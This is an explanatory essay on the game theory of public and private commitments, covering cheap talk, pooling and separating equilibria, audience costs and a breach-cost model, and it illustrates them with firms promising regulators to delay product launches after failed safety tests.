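# Public and private commitments: when a promise is informative if the promiser gains from faking it

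## What a promise tells the listener, and what "public" means

A commitment is a statement that binds, or claims to bind, the speaker's later conduct. The simplest example is a promise; others include threats, treaties, product warranties and the safety frameworks that AI developers publish. Economists and political scientists treat commitments as signals, meaning evidence about a party that knows more about itself than its listeners do. But a party that gains from being believed has a reason to promise whether or not it intends to deliver. People often try to solve this problem by asking for the promise in public, which sometimes helps and sometimes makes no difference or does harm.

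Suppose a firm is about to launch a product. In a closed meeting, it tells its regulator that it will delay the launch if a particular safety test fails. A week later, it repeats the promise in a press release. Many more people now know what the firm said, but the firm wanted the regulator's confidence on both occasions, and repeating the promise took almost no effort. If every firm in its position would have issued the same press release, including firms that would launch even if the test failed, the regulator learns nothing about this firm by reading it.

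### Cheap talk and the incentive to misrepresent

The firm is the signaller, the party that makes the commitment. The regulator is the receiver, who has to decide how far to rely on it. The firm's type is whatever it knows about itself that the regulator does not. In the launch case, type is mainly how much a delay would cost the firm. A firm with plenty of cash can wait out a three-month delay, while a firm with a loan falling due cannot, and only the firm knows its own finances. A firm that will not deliver still gains if the regulator mistakes it for one that will, and this gain is its incentive to misrepresent.

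Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained how rational states can end up fighting when they have "private information" and "incentives to misrepresent" it. Both sides lose something in a war, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to it. Fearon's model shows why one state can't find that settlement simply by asking the other whether it would fight. State A decides how much to take from state B, and B may first announce which interests it would go to war over. If A took less after a fierce announcement, B would make one whatever its real willingness to fight, and A would learn nothing from it. So A makes the same demand whatever B says (leaving aside cases where A picks its demand at random), and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

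Fearon's historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian Foreign Minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning turned out to be true, but it had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this even if it would not fight. Three days earlier the German Secretary of State, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Historians still dispute how far Germany's leaders wanted the war, so the episode illustrates the mechanism but is not strong evidence for it.

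The Russian warning was close to what economists call cheap talk, a message that takes no effort to send and carries no penalty if false. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, which starts with even odds and must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. If an able Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other, while a less able Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other, she will tell the truth and Rayco can safely believe her. But if the less able Sally also gets 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors performance closely, she will claim high ability either way. Rayco then has to rely on its even odds, which, given the payoffs in the example, means giving her the undemanding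 job. The able Sally loses out even though she is telling the truth, because a less able Sally would say anything she could say.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. The firm with the product launch fails this test, since it wants the regulator's trust whichever type it is. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general rule: where the sender always wants the same action from the receiver, every equilibrium of a cheap-talk game is uninformative. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own part alone.)

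Sally was talking about a fixed fact, whereas a promise is about what the speaker will do later, and making it may change what the speaker wants to do. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. In an example they take from the game theorist Robert Aumann, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the one hunting stag gets 0 and the one hunting rabbits gets 8. When Artemis says "I'll hunt stag" and expects Calliope to believe her, stag is her best choice, because it gets her 9 instead of 8. But she would also want Calliope to believe her if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then get 8 instead of 7. The promise is therefore self-committing but not self-signalling. Aumann concluded that Calliope should ignore it. Farrell and Rabin found his argument strong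 but still suspected that talk would help a good deal.

A bare promise to delay a launch is less informative than Artemis's. It resembles the promise "I will put in high effort" in a prisoner's dilemma, where each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does. Once the regulator has relaxed, a firm that is short of cash still gains by launching after a failed test. Theory therefore predicts that the promise carries no information, though Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests.

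### Pooling and separating

Types pool when they all send the same message and separate when they send different ones. The terms go back at least to Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, where the types are customers with a high or low risk of accident and the insurer cannot tell which is which. The customers pool if both groups buy the same policy and separate if they buy different ones. If an equilibrium exists in this model, it is separating. High-risk customers buy full cover, and low-risk customers buy partial cover at a better price. High-risk customers do not find the better price worth the gap in protection, so the insurer can infer customers' risk from the policy they choose.

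*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) also applies the terms "pooling" and "separating" to claims. In a pooling equilibrium, the receiver keeps her initial beliefs and acts on them. In a separating equilibrium, the claim fully reveals the truth. This can last only if the speaker has no reason to lie in either of the two possible states of the world, because if he would lie in one state, the receiver could no longer trust the same claim when it was true.

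Some promises do help the listener tell one kind of promiser from another. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives the example of car warranties. The maker of a good car can offer to pay for repairs for ten years because it expects to make very few. The maker of a bad car could print the same offer at the same cost, but it would have to pay for far more repairs, so it offers only two years.

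### Credibility and signal strength

Trust in a promise often refers to either of two quantities. Credibility is the probability that the signaller will keep a promise once made. Signal strength is how much more likely signallers who would keep the promise are to make it than those who would not. The listener cares about credibility when she decides what to do next. Signal strength measures how much she learned from hearing the promise, and it can be zero even when credibility is high.

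Bayes' rule in its odds form connects the two. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in a form that fits promises directly:

odds after the promise = odds before the promise × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(makes the promise, if it would keep it) ÷ P(makes the promise, if it would break it)

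The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a signal. Doctors use it to assess diagnostic tests, dividing the rate of positive results among the sick by the rate among the healthy. A test that comes out positive for every patient has a ratio of 1, so its result doesn't help a doctor distinguish the sick from the healthy.

Here are two invented industries of 100 firms each, in which the regulator knows the overall proportions but cannot tell one firm from another.

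| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that would keep the promise | 80 | 30 |
| Of these, firms that make it | 80 | 27 |
| Firms that would break the promise | 20 | 70 |
| Of these, firms that make it | 20 | 7 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 9 |
| Chance that a firm would keep it, before it speaks | 80% | 30% |
| Chance after it promises (credibility) | 80% | 79% |
| Chance after it declines to promise | no firm declines | 5% |

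In industry B, nine in ten reliable firms promise and one in ten unreliable ones do, a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Before the promise, the odds that a firm is reliable are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of about 3.9, a probability of 79%. In industry A every firm promises, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A regulator who looked only at how often firms kept their promises would see almost the same record in both industries, 80 out of 100 in A and 27 out of 34 in B. She couldn't tell from this that a promise is strong evidence of reliability in B and no evidence in A. For that she has to look at which firms declined to promise, or find out how often unreliable firms promise.

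The usual case probably lies somewhere between full pooling and full separation. Slantchev models a crisis in which a challenger gains 10 if it escalates and its opponent gives way. If escalating lowers a weak challenger's payoff by 11, it stays out even when it is sure to win, and only tough challengers escalate. If escalating lowers its payoff by 7, a successful bluff gains it 3, and some weak challengers will try one. If the opponent initially thinks weak and tough challengers are equally likely, a quarter of the weak ones bluff under Slantchev's formula, while all the tough ones escalate. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, so seeing a challenger escalate raises the opponent's belief that it is tough from 50% to 80%, though a fifth of the challengers that escalate are bluffing.

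People are not very good at judging ratios like these. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) proposed that people often know in which direction news should shift their beliefs but not by how much, so they make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. They tested this in settings ranging from abstract experiments to sports betting and financial markets, and report overinference from weak signals in all of them. They did not study promises to regulators, but a promise that nearly every firm makes is a weak signal with an obvious direction, so their account predicts that listeners will make too much of it.

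A likelihood ratio of 1 does not make a promise pointless. Suppose that 50 of 100 firms would keep a promise they made in private, and that 80 would keep the same promise made in public, because breaking it in front of others would cost them something. Suppose also that all 100 make the promise in either setting. The ratio is 1 both times, so the regulator learns nothing about any particular firm when it speaks. She can nevertheless rely on the public promise more, at 80% against 50%, because the setting has changed what some firms will do. This is a binding effect: the commitment alters the signaller's later conduct. A selection effect is the other thing, where the commitment reveals the signaller's type because those who would break it are less willing to make it. (In the formula, "would keep it" has to mean this promise in this setting, or the two effects get mixed up.)

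*Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2008) models how a public commitment can work just by binding the leader who makes it. One state privately knows whether its willingness to fight is high or low, and its leader can publicly commit to obtaining some minimum share of a disputed territory. Under certain conditions both types commit to the same moderate share, so the opponent learns nothing about which type it faces. But the low-resolve type can no longer accept as little as before without being penalized at home. The opponent had been tempted to gamble on a small offer that only this type would accept. That offer now has to be larger, so the gamble saves the opponent less. It makes the large offer that both types accept, and the chance of war falls. An observer who saw peace follow the commitment might well conclude, wrongly, that the commitment had revealed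 the state's resolve. In other equilibria of the model, the two types do reveal themselves by committing to different shares, but the high-resolve type has to commit to so much that no settlement remains which both sides prefer to war, and it ends up fighting.

### Three things that "public" can mean

In the comparison between private and public promises, "public" has had three meanings that should be kept apart. It can mean that others see that the signaller made the promise, that they see what the signaller later does, or that a breach is traceable, meaning the evidence allows people to tell a choice to break the promise from bad luck. Any of these can be present without the other two, as some invented cases show.

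A restaurant puts up a sign saying that its kitchen throws out fish after two days. Every customer can read the promise, but none can see whether the kitchen keeps it. Even if a diner falls ill, nobody can tell whether the fish was old or the diner caught something elsewhere.

A ferry company privately tells the harbour master that it will run the seven o'clock crossing unless the weather is dangerous. One rough morning the boat stays at its mooring. Only the company's conduct is visible in this case. Everyone on the quay can see that the boat has not sailed, but they don't know about the promise, and only the captain can judge whether the swell further out was dangerous or the bookings were thin.

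A laboratory technician privately promises her supervisor that she will not open a certain freezer at night. She works alone, so nobody watches whether she keeps the promise. The freezer's lock opens only with a personal code and records each use, though no one reads the record unless something goes missing. If she breaks the promise, anyone who has cause to check the record will be able to tell that she didn't open the freezer by accident.

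Much of the theory considers only whether the promise itself is visible. When Farrell and Gibbons compare public with private claims, "public" means that two audiences hear the same statement at once. They set reputation aside, and nobody in their model checks anything afterwards. Even so, adding a second listener can make honest talk possible or rule it out. The other two kinds of visibility matter for a different reason. A signaller has less to fear from breaking a promise if nobody can see the breach or attribute it to a decision.

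The firm's press release makes its promise visible. Anyone will be able to see the launch too, but the test result sits on the firm's own servers, so outsiders can't tell whether the firm launched after a pass or a fail. If the result leaks, the firm can say that a sensor was faulty or that the test measured the wrong thing, and outsiders will find it hard to show otherwise unless somebody wrote down beforehand what would count as failing. In the closed meeting, the regulator could have asked for the raw results and set the pass mark. If she did, she can see the firm's conduct and trace a breach of the promise it made to her privately, so she probably has more reason to rely on that promise than on the press release.

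## How an audience makes a false promise expensive

A firm that wants its regulator to believe a promise can reduce what it would gain by breaking it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes how people do this when they haggle. They irreversibly give up some freedom of choice, in plain view of the other side.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. If he says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth. His limit is now $16,000, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it.

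The buyer binds himself at the seller's expense, but binding oneself can also help the person who hears a promise. Schelling points out that few people would lend to a corporation or sign a contract with it if it lacked the legal "right" to be sued, even though that right looks like a burden once a suit arrives. His harsher example is a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have good reason to talk. One way out is for the prisoner to confess to something that exposes him to blackmail, which makes his promise believable even though only the kidnapper has heard it.

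A private promise can be very well secured, but an audience adds the loss of reputation, a penalty that is hard to write into a contract. Schelling thought that pledging one's reputation was sometimes the only way to commit. A union that bargains with many employers can refuse to give ground to one of them because the others would notice if it did. Such a pledge works only if outsiders know both the original position and the final outcome.

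An audience also makes it harder to get out of a commitment by agreement. The seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and he would probably accept, since he expects to win nothing otherwise. A buyer who had bet with many people would be much harder to release. Similarly, a firm that has promised in public has no single person who can release it, as a regulator could quietly do if the promise were private.

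### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can back a threat or commitment. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they back down. They can also sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilizing troops, which they can't recover whatever they do next. In Fearon's model, leaders don't bluff in equilibrium with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, but at a greater risk of war.

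Some numbers from Slantchev illustrate how sinking costs differs from tying hands. A weak challenger gets −10 if it gives way to an opponent that resists and −12 if it fights, so it gives way. If it has already spent 11 on mobilizing, the payoffs become −21 and −23, and it still gives way. The spending may reveal the challenger's type, but it doesn't affect the later choice. Now suppose that the leader has instead promised in public not to back down, and that doing so would bring a humiliation that lowers the challenger's payoff by 6. Giving way now yields −16 and fighting still yields −12, so even the weak challenger fights. Tying hands can therefore change the later choice as well as reveal the challenger's type.

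Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which earlier writers had often confused. But real measures tend to combine the two. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilization costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. Bluffing is possible in a model with both effects, which suggests that Fearon's no-bluffing result holds only for measures that do just one or the other.

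### Audience costs

The best-known way of tying hands is to make a threat in public. If a leader then backs down, onlookers impose a penalty that *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) calls an audience cost. The onlookers may be voters or, in an autocracy, generals and heads of the secret police. Slantchev adds foreign audiences, since allies may abandon a state that backs down and enemies may start to bully it.

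In Fearon's model, two states dispute a prize, and at every moment each can escalate, back down or attack. A state that backs down loses the prize and incurs an audience cost, which grows for as long as the public confrontation lasts. Each state knows its own cost of war but not the other's. A state with a very high cost of war becomes less and less willing to continue the confrontation, so each side can learn about the other's cost of war from its refusal to back down.

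Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, analyzes a simple case in which both states know everything about each other. In an illustrative version, each state would lose 12 from war, and audience costs grow by 3 a week for state A and by 2 a week for state B. After four weeks A would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, so from then on it will not back down, while B reaches that point only after six weeks. B can foresee that it would have to give way in week four, when its audience costs would be 8. It therefore gives way on the first day, when they are zero, and the state with the stricter audience wins without a fight.

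A strict audience is not always an advantage. Özyurt changes the model so that each state may be a stubborn type that never backs down. A state that isn't stubborn can pretend to be, and in equilibrium it quits at a rate just high enough to make the other side willing to wait. The faster A's audience costs grow, the more A loses by waiting, so the more likely B must be to quit in any given week. Each week B stays in is therefore stronger evidence that B is stubborn. If the initial chance of stubbornness was high, or the prize is small compared with the cost of war, B's growing reputation for stubbornness can outweigh A's advantage. Özyurt finds that faster growth in audience costs can hurt a state in this way, but a higher level of them always helps.

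### A small model of the breach cost

Audience costs are part of what a signaller stands to lose by breaking its word. The model below combines the parts for the firm that promises to delay its launch if a safety test fails. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

A delay would cost the firm c, which only the firm knows. Across firms, c is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for $10 million. A firm that stays silent gets nothing. A firm that promises gets v times the regulator's belief that it will keep the promise, so v is the prize for being fully believed. The expected cost of breaking the promise is the breach cost k:

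k = m + qK

Here m is the internal penalty for lying, such as the managers' discomfort, q is the chance of being caught, and K is the penalty for being caught. Suppose that for a private promise m is 0.1, q is 0.2 and K is 0.5, so k is 0.2. If going public raises q to 0.5 and K to 1, k rises to 0.6. Because q multiplies K, even a very angry audience adds nothing to k if it can't find out about the breach.

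A firm that has promised will keep its word if c is at most k, since the delay then costs no more than the breach. The other firms are would-be breakers. Take the case where v is below 1 and k is below v, so that the prize for being believed is less than the costliest delay but more than the cost of a breach. If all the would-be breakers promised, the chance that a promise would hold would be only k. Each firm's reward would be vk, which is less than k, so the breakers would do better to stay silent. But if they all stayed silent, every promise would be sincere, and any one of them could gain v − k by bluffing. In equilibrium some of them bluff, just enough of them to make bluffing and silence equally attractive:

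v × credibility = k

credibility = k/v

All the reliable firms promise, because the reward equals k and keeping the promise costs them no more than k. In another equilibrium, the regulator believes no promise and no firm makes one. The results below are for 100 firms and v = 0.8.

| | k = 0.2 | k = 0.4 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that would keep the promise, all of which make it | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
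| Firms that would break the promise | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, firms that make it | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Share of would-be breakers who promise | 75% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Total number of firms that promise | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Credibility | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 | no limit |

Eighty firms promise in every column, so a regulator who only counted promises couldn't tell an industry where three-quarters of them were worthless from one where every firm meant what it said. As the breach cost rises, some firms that would have broken the promise would now keep it, and for each firm that switches, one bluff disappears. The total stays at 80 because the model spreads the cost of delay evenly. With a different spread, the total could rise or fall, but it would still be a poor guide to the quality of the promises. As long as some bluffers stay silent,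 the formula k/v doesn't depend on the even spread, because it comes only from the bluffers' indifference.

The table also shows how much of the gain comes from binding and how much from selection. If going public raises k from 0.2 to 0.6, credibility rises by 50 points, from 25% to 75%. If every firm promised regardless, credibility would equal the share of firms that would keep the promise. That share rises from 20% to 60%, so the binding effect is 40 points. Selection adds the other 10 points, because a smaller proportion of the would-be breakers now promise. (The two effects interact, so other ways of dividing the gain give slightly different figures.) On this accounting, selection's share of the gain is always 1 − v, here a fifth. The audience therefore raises credibility mostly by changing what firms do, and much less by showing the regulator which firms were already reliable. Publicity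 can also raise v, which works against both effects.

In the same model, a sunk cost makes promises more credible without getting more firms to keep them. Suppose k stays at 0.2, but every firm that promises pays a non-refundable fee of 0.2. A bluffer then needs a reward of 0.4 to break even, so credibility is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 50%, the same as in the column where k is 0.4. But the fee gives no firm a reason to delay its launch, so only 20 firms keep the promise and 20 others bluff. When k is 0.4, 40 firms keep their word. The regulator can trust a single promise equally in both cases, but she gets twice as many safe delays from the higher breach penalty as from the fee.

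Firms in this model know in advance how much they would lose by breaking a promise. In *Pre‐play promises, threats and commitments under partial credibility* (2024), players learn the economic and psychological losses from reneging only when the time comes to act. In equilibrium, both players make promises, and these partly work when one player's restraint makes restraint more attractive to the other. When one player's restraint instead tempts the other to push harder, players can use promises to signal aggression, and one of them may end up worse off than if neither could communicate.

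### Four kinds of cost, and how people judge them

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two devices differ both in when the cost arises and in whether it depends on what the signaller does later. Sunk costs arise immediately, regardless of later actions, while tied-hands costs arise later and depend on those actions. The other two combinations are instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs arise later, whatever the signaller does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country to show that it will defend that country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Reducible costs arise immediately, but the signaller can recover or offset them by following through.

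Quek's examples of reducible costs include Kennedy's evacuation of service families from the Guantanamo base during the Cuban missile crisis. The evacuation would have made a war less costly to fight, though it might not have helped the United States win. Someone who has already packed their bags when they threaten to move out after a quarrel has also reduced the cost of following through. In the breach-cost model, if a firm pays x of the cost of a delay in advance, it will keep its promise whenever the remaining c − x is at most k. This is the same as raising the breach cost from k to k + x.

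In December 2017, Quek ran four experiments to see how onlookers judge the four kinds of cost. The participants were 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They all read that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

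| Kind of cost | When X pays | Does it depend on following through? | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs all made the threat more believable than a costless one. Quek claims the same for instalment costs in the abstract, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Low costs helped only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, the rating fell slightly between cost 0 and cost 2, but none of these falls was significant. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve.

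Quek concludes that reducible costs are the exception because they work even when they are small. The ratings at cost 0 give some reason to doubt this. The average ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four costless versions, so the wording alone seems to have affected the ratings considerably. The tied-hands and reducible versions also describe almost the same incentive. In the first, X pays 10 if it fails to carry out the threat. In the second, X has already paid 10 and gets it back only if it follows through. Participants rated the two almost identically at the high cost. Ratings rose more steeply for the reducible version mainly because they started so low, and at cost 2 people still believed it less than a tied-hands threat that cost nothing.

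The experiments measured belief in imaginary threats, so they cannot show whether a signaller with more to lose is more reliable. They do suggest that people respond to costs less smoothly than the formula k/v implies. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read the costless version found the threat credible, although the model gives such a threat no credibility. The model also predicts that a tied-hands cost of 2 would raise belief, but it did not.

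### When the audience forgives

All of this assumes that onlookers will punish a broken promise, but they may not if the promiser explains it well. A firm that launches a product after a failed test can say that its customers urgently needed it. Some such explanations are true, and an audience that ignored them all would be punishing firms for sensible decisions. Quek describes the research on whether costly signals work in practice as mixed, and the survey and archival evidence on threats between states leaves doubt about how often audiences punish.

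Forgiveness lowers the penalty, K. In the public case above, m was 0.1, q was 0.5 and K was 1, so the breach cost was 0.6 and credibility was 75%. If the firm expects its excuse to halve K, the breach cost falls to 0.35 and credibility to 44%. This is still higher than the private promise's 25%, so publicity can still help when the audience is somewhat lenient.

The damage is greater if the regulator doesn't notice the leniency and still believes that 75% of promises will hold. Each firm that promises then gets a reward of 0.6 and risks losing only 0.35 if it breaks the promise, so every would-be breaker promises. All 100 firms promise, but only 35 would keep their word. The regulator sees more promises than before and relies on each as much as she did, when she should rely on it less than half as much.

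Schelling wrote that someone who has to retreat from a commitment needs a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment" that will persuade the other side. Vague terms make such a reinterpretation easy to find. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, announced that European countries with sound policies would get more aid and the others less. But it had not set the base amounts, which would partly be a matter of judgment, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished any country. Schelling reports that the announced plan "suffered from implausibility".

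The signaller often chooses vague terms on purpose. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states mostly avoid tying their hands because they fear that a binding commitment will draw them into the wrong war. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible language that lets a member stay out of an ally's war without clearly violating the treaty. Given that language, he finds no clear violations. A clean record under such a treaty is weak evidence that the members are reliable, because the treaty gave them so much room to stay out. Reiter thinks that states would rather sink costs, which adds some credibility and leaves them free to change their minds. He limits the claim to commitments to go to war, where inflexibility can do enormous harm. A firm that delays a product has less to fear from a binding promise, but its lawyers will have similar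 reasons to prefer one it can get out of.

Schelling's remedy was to tie the commitment to visible acts and fix the limits beforehand, even if they are somewhat arbitrary. A firm that promises to delay "if serious concerns remain" can argue about the word "serious" after the test, while one that has named a pass mark has less to argue about. He also suggested dividing a large threat into small ones. A donor that threatens to end all aid over a misuse of funds may not be believed, because ending it would hurt the donor too, but it can credibly threaten to cut a little for each misuse. Similarly, customers and investors who would never ruin a firm over one late test report might well accept a modest fine for each week the report is overdue.

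## When going public makes a promise less informative

In the breach-cost model, as long as some would-be breakers stay silent, credibility equals k/v, the cost of breaking the promise divided by the prize for being believed. Going public usually raises both. A firm that privately promises its regulator to delay a launch after a failed safety test gains only the regulator's confidence. If it makes the same promise in a press release, customers may also buy more of its products, investors may worry less about lawsuits, and engineers may be more eager to work there. A firm that would launch anyway wants these benefits as much as an honest one does.

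Suppose a private promise has a prize of 0.4 and a breach cost of 0.2, where 1 is the cost of the most expensive delay. A press release doubles the prize to 0.8 but raises the breach cost only to 0.3, since outsiders cannot see the test result and would struggle to prove a breach. As before, 100 firms have delay costs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | Private promise | Public promise |
|---|---|---|
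| Prize (v) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Breach cost (k) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Firms that promise | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, firms that would keep the promise | 20 | 30 |
| Of these, firms that would break it | 20 | 50 |
| Credibility | 50% | 37.5% |
| Share of all would-be breakers who promise | 25% | 71% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.4 |

Making the promise in a press release gets ten more firms to delay after a failed test, but it also draws in thirty more bluffers, so each promise is less informative. A regulator who mainly wants delays should prefer public promises. One who has to decide which firms to inspect learns more from private ones. When promises are private, 60 firms decline to make one, and she knows none of them would delay, which leaves 40 to look into. When promises are public, only 20 firms decline, and 50 of the other 80 are bluffing.

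Credibility falls whenever the prize grows by a larger proportion than the breach cost. Here the prize doubles, so the breach cost would have to double to 0.4 to keep credibility at 50%. Even then the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, because the binding effect would be maintaining credibility while a larger share of the would-be breakers made the promise. To bring the ratio back to 4, the breach cost would have to reach about 0.73, and firms would then keep 92% of their promises.

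Going public can make a promise less informative only if some audience rewards promises without being able to check them. If only the regulator cares about the promise, a press release doesn't increase what the promiser gains by making it, so publicity can only raise the promise's credibility.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, find a similar effect in a model where people differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can do more to look good. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about who is good at looking good and less about how people would otherwise behave. Additional observers can raise the stakes, so showing them someone's actions can leave the existing observers worse informed. Similarly, when the whole market reads a safety pledge, the regulator might learn mostly which firms have capable communications staff. The argument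 depends on the two traits varying separately. If every firm could improve its image equally easily, the regulator could discount what she saw.

### A field experiment with student workshops

Exley and Naecker (2017), in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, tested whether people take on a costly commitment more readily when someone else can see them do it. Stanford's Haas Center for Public Service wastes food and materials at its free workshops because many students sign up and don't come. For thirteen workshops in early 2013 and 2014, the sign-up form offered students a $15 gift card if they attended. Most could also choose how much of the $15 to forfeit if they didn't, from nothing to the full amount.

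In the private condition, students read on the form that nobody running the workshops would learn what they had chosen. In the public condition, they read that the program director, who knew most of them personally, would see their choices next to their names. The director recorded attendance in both conditions, so the conditions differed only in whether the director could see the commitment.

| | Private (29 students) | Public (31 students) |
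|---|---|---|
| Put some money at stake | 41% | 65% |
| Put the full $15 at stake | 31% | 55% |
| Average amount at stake | $5.17 | $8.87 |
| Attended, all students | 52% | 58% |
| Attended, students with money at stake | 50% | 55% |
| Attended, students with none at stake | 53% | 64% |

The difference in the average amount was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046). The difference in the share of students who committed was not significant at that level in a simple comparison (p = 0.073), but it was in the regressions. None of the differences in attendance was significant. Among twenty students who got the $15 whether or not they came, 55% attended.

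These percentages give a rough likelihood ratio for each condition. In public, 11 of the 18 students who attended had committed money, as had 9 of the 13 who stayed away, a ratio of about 0.9. In private, 6 of the 15 who attended had committed money, as had 6 of the 14 who stayed away, again a ratio of about 0.9. The director would have learned almost nothing from either kind of commitment about who would attend. Publicity can't have made the commitments much less informative, because they were barely informative in private. With only 60 students, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large difference in attendance.

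The extra commitments cost students an average of $3.71 in the public condition and $2.76 in the private one, though this difference was not significant either. Exley and Naecker suggest that some students knew their schedules were overbooked and were willing to "pay not to attend", so that the director would think well of them if they couldn't come. Eight students who missed a workshop later mentioned illness, forgetting, and unexpected work as reasons. If Exley and Naecker are right, these overbooked students were honestly signalling that they valued the workshop, but a director who took the signal as a forecast of attendance would have misread it.

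Suppose 65% of firms sign a public pledge when only 41% would have made the same commitment in private. A regulator can't tell from the increase whether publicity has made any firm more likely to deliver. To find out, she would have to compare the later conduct of the firms that signed with that of the firms that didn't.

### One statement, two listeners

The customers in the press-release example increase the firm's gain from being believed, because the firm wants them to believe the same thing as the regulator. A new audience can also reduce that gain. Farrell and Gibbons worked out when a second listener increases a speaker's honesty and when she reduces it.

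In their model, a speaker knows which of two states of the world is true. If the first listener believes the truth, he gets v₁ in state 1 and v₂ in state 2, and if she believes the opposite he gets nothing. (These payoffs are separate from the prize v.) The corresponding payoffs for the second listener are w₁ and w₂. Honest talk with one listener in private is possible only if the speaker does at least as well with the truth as with a lie in both states:

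first listener: v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0

second listener: w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0

In public both listeners hear the same statement, so the speaker has to weigh the two effects together:

both listeners: v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0

One of their examples is a firm that wants bond-raters to think its profits are high and a trade union to think they are low. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate this case.

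| | Payoff from the raters knowing the truth | Payoff from the union knowing the truth | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: profits are high | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| State 2: profits are low | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In a private meeting with the raters, the firm would claim high profits even when they were low, since admitting the truth would leave it 1 worse off. It would also privately tell the union that profits were low even when they were high, so neither listener can believe it. But if it has to tell both the same thing, it gains 1 by telling the truth, whether profits are high or low. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

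A second listener can also make a speaker dishonest, as when a student can read her own letter of recommendation. Suppose it is worth 2 to the teacher for the employer to know the truth about a strong student, and 1 for the employer to know the truth about a weak one. The teacher also gains 1 if a strong student reads that she is strong, but loses 3 if a weak one reads that she is weak. He is honest when only the employer reads the letter. If the student reads it too, honesty about a weak student gives him 1 − 3 = −2, so he praises everyone and the employer learns nothing. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that public treaty talks could go wrong in the same way, with negotiators posturing for the people at home.

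Speaking publicly to the same two audiences can make a statement more or less informative, depending on which audience matters more to the speaker. A firm might be truthful with its investors but want to scare off a potential rival whatever the facts. If it cares more about the investors, the rival can learn something from its public statements, but if it cares more about the rival, even the investors can no longer believe what it says publicly.

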